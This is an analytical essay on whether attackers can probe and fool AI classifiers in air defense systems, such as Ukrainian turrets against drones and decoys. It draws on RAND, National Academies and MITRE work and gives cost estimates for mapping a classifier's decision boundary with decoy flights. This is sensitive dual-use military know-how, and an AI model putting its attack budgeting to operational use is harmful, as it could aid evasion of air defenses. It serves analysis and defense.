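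The Indian government's account, the Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*, describes the system as automated throughout and never mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. It claims that Akashteer stopped every incoming projectile and acted faster than anything else in the world. An account that makes such strong claims would probably have mentioned AI if it were central to the system. Akashteer may contain some machine learning, but the public evidence does not show it.

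These sources also don't document any classifier in service that separates armed drones from decoys on radar. Decoy raids would test that kind of model most directly. In 2025, the analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA that AI "could eventually" help defenders tell the two apart by comparing size, engine sound and flight pattern. Armed forces may have such software and keep it secret. The models that Ukraine has acknowledged mostly use camera images and sound, and they detect, track and aim at targets.

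### What the attacker controls and sees

A person who queries an online image classifier sets the value of every pixel. A drone's owner can choose its speed, height, course and paint, but distance, angle, light and weather also affect the image that reaches the model. If a turret's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 10 degrees, it sees a strip about 175 meters across at a distance of one kilometer. Each pixel then covers about nine centimeters, so a drone with a 2.5-meter wingspan is about 27 pixels wide. Most painted details smaller than a pixel blur together, and the pixels change constantly as the drone approaches.

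A radar classifier would be easier to query, because an attacker using a false target can set the echo's strength and apparent movement directly, as the Palladium team did.

The attacker also sees much less of the output than someone who queries an online classifier, because he has to wait for gunfire or an interceptor. If neither comes, the model may have classified the drone as a bird, or the drone may have been out of range or at a bad angle for the gun.

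As in the Palladium tests, the turret's response may also depend on a human operator. Suppose the model recognizes 90 percent of a certain type of drone and the operator confirms 80 percent of those. Out of 100 drones, the turret fires at 72. Of the other 28, the model missed 10 and the operator held fire on 18, so an observer who blamed the model every time would be wrong in almost two cases out of three. The disagreement between Babel and ITC.ua matters because an attacker wouldn't have this problem with a turret that fires by itself. Even then, a drone over Kyiv may come within reach of a turret, a gun crew and a fighter on the same flight, and each may react for its own reasons.

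A model is easier to study than a human crew in two respects. Radar operators who saw the same false target 96 times would become suspicious, bored or more skilled, while a model that nobody updates responds to the last approach exactly as it did to the first. Copies of a model also behave alike, whereas human crews would each have their own habits. If all 12 turrets run the same software, an attacker can pool their reactions, and whatever fools one will probably fool the rest.

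But the defender can update every copy at once, and the attacker's earlier measurements then describe a model that is no longer in use. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, estimates that engineers need days to weeks to develop a fix and only hours to install it as a software update. How long it takes to notice the problem depends heavily on luck and on how often people check the system.

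An update can also help the attacker. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study for the US Air Force, warns that an enemy can influence a model whose owner retrains it on data from operations. If Ukraine trained a classifier on every drone it recorded, Russia would choose some of the training examples.

### A rough budget for the attacker

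Bendett's list suggests that a drone's owner can vary a fifth quantity, engine noise, along with speed, height, course and echo size. If the decision boundary is roughly flat, five answers for each quantity, or 25 in all, are enough to locate it. The table uses a cost of $10,000 per flight, the Ukrainian intelligence service's estimate for Russia's cheap foam and plywood drones, and assumes one clear reaction a day.

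| Task | Flights | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the boundary in five quantities, with every answer correct | 25 | $250,000 | 25 days |
| The same, with five flights for every answer | 125 | $1.25 million | 4 months |
| The same, measuring the chance of a reaction to within 0.1 at every setting | 2,400 | $24 million | 6.6 years |
| Locate a flat boundary in the 150,000 pixel values of a photograph | 750,000 | $7.5 billion | about 2,000 years |

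The second row allows for hidden reactions. If a defense that notices a drone reacts visibly only half the time, one flight without a reaction is weak evidence that the drone went unnoticed, but five in a row would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. If 12 of the 25 settings drew no reaction, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that the defense had noticed the drone in at least one of them.

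The third row uses the 96 runs per setting from the Palladium calculation. A sensible experimenter would need fewer, because a few flights make the answer obvious far from the boundary, and would fly most of the drones close to it.

An attacker probing air defenses must also wait for each answer, while online attackers receive a reply almost at once and use it to choose the next query. An attacker with many drones can avoid the wait by testing all the settings on the same night. Thirty settings for each of five quantities would take 150 decoys, fewer than the 242 long-range drones that Russia launched on an average night in May 2026. But those decoys would meet different guns, crews and weather, and someone would have to record what happened to each one.

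Russia already sends decoys to distract crews and use up ammunition, so learning from them may add little more than the cost of cameras and receivers. That added cost reflects the attacker's burden better than the full $10,000 cost of a flight, which is about four million times that of one query to the commercial image service that researchers attacked in 2018. An alarm also does the attacker less harm than it does online, where it may close the attacker's account. Most decoys are one-way drones, so their owner loses them whether or not the defense reacts.

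A large air force could therefore do what the first two rows describe, at least if most of the reactions come from one kind of defense that stays unchanged for a few months. It would learn rough thresholds, such as the speed below which the defense stops reacting. The CIA used similar methods to get useful information about Soviet radars, which contained no machine learning.

An attacker can't use drone flights to attack a camera's pixels because he can't fly a drone past the camera twice and produce two images that differ only in a few chosen pixels. The number of flights needed is a smaller obstacle. An attacker rarely needs a complete map of the classifier's decision boundary, and the best recent label-only attacks often fool an image classifier in fewer than 100 queries. A hundred drones would cost only $1 million.

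### The case that behavior reveals the model

An air defense is useful only if it reacts to real aircraft, and its owner cannot hide those reactions from the people flying the aircraft. On this view, classifying the software makes little difference, because an enemy can study what it does.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of the ways attackers work against AI systems, gives this argument some official support. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. The catalog's category "AI Model Access" ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical environment where the model's data is collected. Its entry *Physical Environment Access* says that an attacker who can reach that environment can influence the model and carry out modified versions of digital attacks. A separate entry, *Physical Countermeasures*, includes decoys among the objects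 that attackers may use to disrupt a model.

This definition only requires the attacker to supply inputs, so anyone who can fly a drone in front of a sensor has physical environment access to the model behind it. Query access also requires seeing the model's outputs, so an attacker who never learns what happened after the drone flew past does not have it.

The National Academies' main finding is that published attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, because of the ordinary protections around those systems. But they also describe attacks that need no such access. An enemy can change the environment so that the model misclassifies an object, or design an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it to the deployed one. The enemy can also make a system respond to many sensor inputs, which the Academies say can expose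 the model's limitations and even some of its training data.

To prevent such attacks, the Air Force would have to deny enemies both data and queries, and the National Academies expect it to rely on cyber defenses for this. Passwords, encryption and limits on network traffic can stop someone from querying a model over a computer network but not from flying a drone into a camera's view, so they solve only part of the problem for a fielded air defense.

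### RAND's experiments on hiding

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labeled 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. They then altered images to fool it, using different amounts of information about the model.

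| What the attacker knew | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would have scored 10 percent, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the model made it nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues call this last case a black-box attack, but it was a transfer attack that used no queries. The attacker designed it on a substitute model he had trained with his own images.

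The experiment therefore does not measure how much queries help, but it does suggest a limit. An attacker using the same method of altering images could hardly learn more from queries than from complete knowledge, which lowered accuracy from 18 to 8 percent. The attacker in this test did most of the damage without probing.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test was a toy problem. The images were 32 pixels on a side, the attacker could change every pixel digitally, and the classifier was simple. They also suspect that the image collection is so uniform that a substitute model trained on it closely resembles the target. When they blurred the attacker's training images to make them less like the defender's, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

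They also tried to hide a real Jeep. They attached large printed patterns to it, drove it through high desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The attacker again had complete knowledge of the three detection models. When the researchers added the patterns digitally to test images, detection fell almost to zero. In the desert, the printed patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because its camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be the size of a football field to work from realistic distances.

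Like the stickers on traffic signs, a pattern also has to keep working from frame to frame. If it hid the vehicle in 99 percent of frames, a camera taking 30 frames a second would still recognize the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, assuming the errors were independent. At that rate, a turret would recognize a jet drone about twice while the drone crossed the last kilometer at 150 meters per second. Two glimpses might be enough to follow a truck but too few to aim at a jet, so this part of the argument is weaker for air defense than for the surveillance Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

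Radar reflectors disrupted recognition in radar images more than stickers did in camera images, but only until the researchers retrained the model. They simulated a foot-wide metal reflector on vehicles in radar images of the ground, which cut the model's score for finding and naming the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56. They also point out that transmitters can put false information into a radar image that fools people as well as software, so an attacker who can do that has no reason to design something that fools only the software.

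Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper, ordinary methods often work better. Smith and Ingram (2025) similarly write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that academic attacks on AI may fail in real conditions, and that breaking into the computers, when possible, is often more practical than calculating how to alter an input.

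The RAND report does mention one attack that used queries in the physical world. FAKEBOB, a method for fooling voice-recognition systems, used only the target's outputs and succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when its designers played the sound through the air. Such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. When the RAND team sent voice clips over a radio, static prevented the software from transcribing even the unaltered ones.

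Zhang and colleagues studied hiding and left decoys for future work. A defender may never notice a drone that his model ignored, but when the model mistakes a decoy for a weapon, he can often find the wreckage. Zhang and colleagues note that he can then train the model on that example, and they expect an attack to work only once if the defender discovers it.

### A false radio call at Pokrovsk

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) draws on his own experience to argue for decoys. In January 2025, he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk where no one knew whether Ukrainian forces still held a nearby trench. Russian forces were listening to the post's radio. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner.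 The Ukrainians learned from this that the Russians held the trench.

This probe was very successful because Maurin chose the input, saw the output within minutes and needed only one answer. It was aimed at people, but he argues that armies should also aim deception at software, by using false signals to mislead the automated systems that combine sensor data and pick targets. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result," and adds that not every targeting process is automated.

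Maurin expects a new false signature to work best when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them. A rejected decoy may still take up an analyst's time. He presents both effects as hypotheses. He has a commercial interest as the founder of a company that makes decoys, but he describes what remains unproven more carefully than most writers on the subject.

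### What secrecy still protects

Probing would reveal very little about a model's secret parameters. A yes-or-no reaction carries at most one bit of information, so the 2,400 flights in the budget would yield at most 300 bytes. An image model with three million parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about three million bytes even at one byte per parameter. An attacker who sees only whether the defenses fire could learn to predict some of the model's decisions, but could not reconstruct its parameters.

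Training data is also hard to extract by probing. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who use a model's confidence about an item to infer whether it was in the training data, but an air defense does not display its confidence. The National Academies do warn that attackers can recover some training data even with limited access to a model. Zhang and colleagues advise the military to protect parameters and training data first. Their experiment only modestly supports that priority, since knowing the training data alone helped their attacker slightly less than knowing the design alone.

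A system's general design is harder to keep secret. Zhang and colleagues write that anyone who learns of a military image-recognition system can be fairly sure it uses a convolutional neural network, the standard design for that task at the time. MITRE writes that organizations often train publicly available designs on their own data, and attackers can use public papers and datasets to build a substitute model.

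The model's parameters are safe only as long as the enemy does not get hold of the equipment. An interceptor drone with a model onboard may miss its target and come down where enemy engineers can find it. Encryption could keep them from reading the memory, but if it failed, they would have white-box access to the model without any probing.

A defender can also keep a model or setting in reserve for war, as radar operators do with wartime reserve modes. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the defender divides the training data among several models, uses one, and keeps the others in case someone steals it. Each model learns from less data, so it is weaker. With the data split three ways, accuracy under the attack that needed no inside knowledge fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent. They recommend the method only when theft is likely.

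A military cannot keep secret how a system in daily use responds. Every drone that comes within range gives its owner a chance to learn what the defense fires at, from how far away and after what delay. Sometimes the defenders disclose such details themselves. The day after President Zelensky announced Ukraine's new turrets, Ihnat told reporters how far they could shoot.
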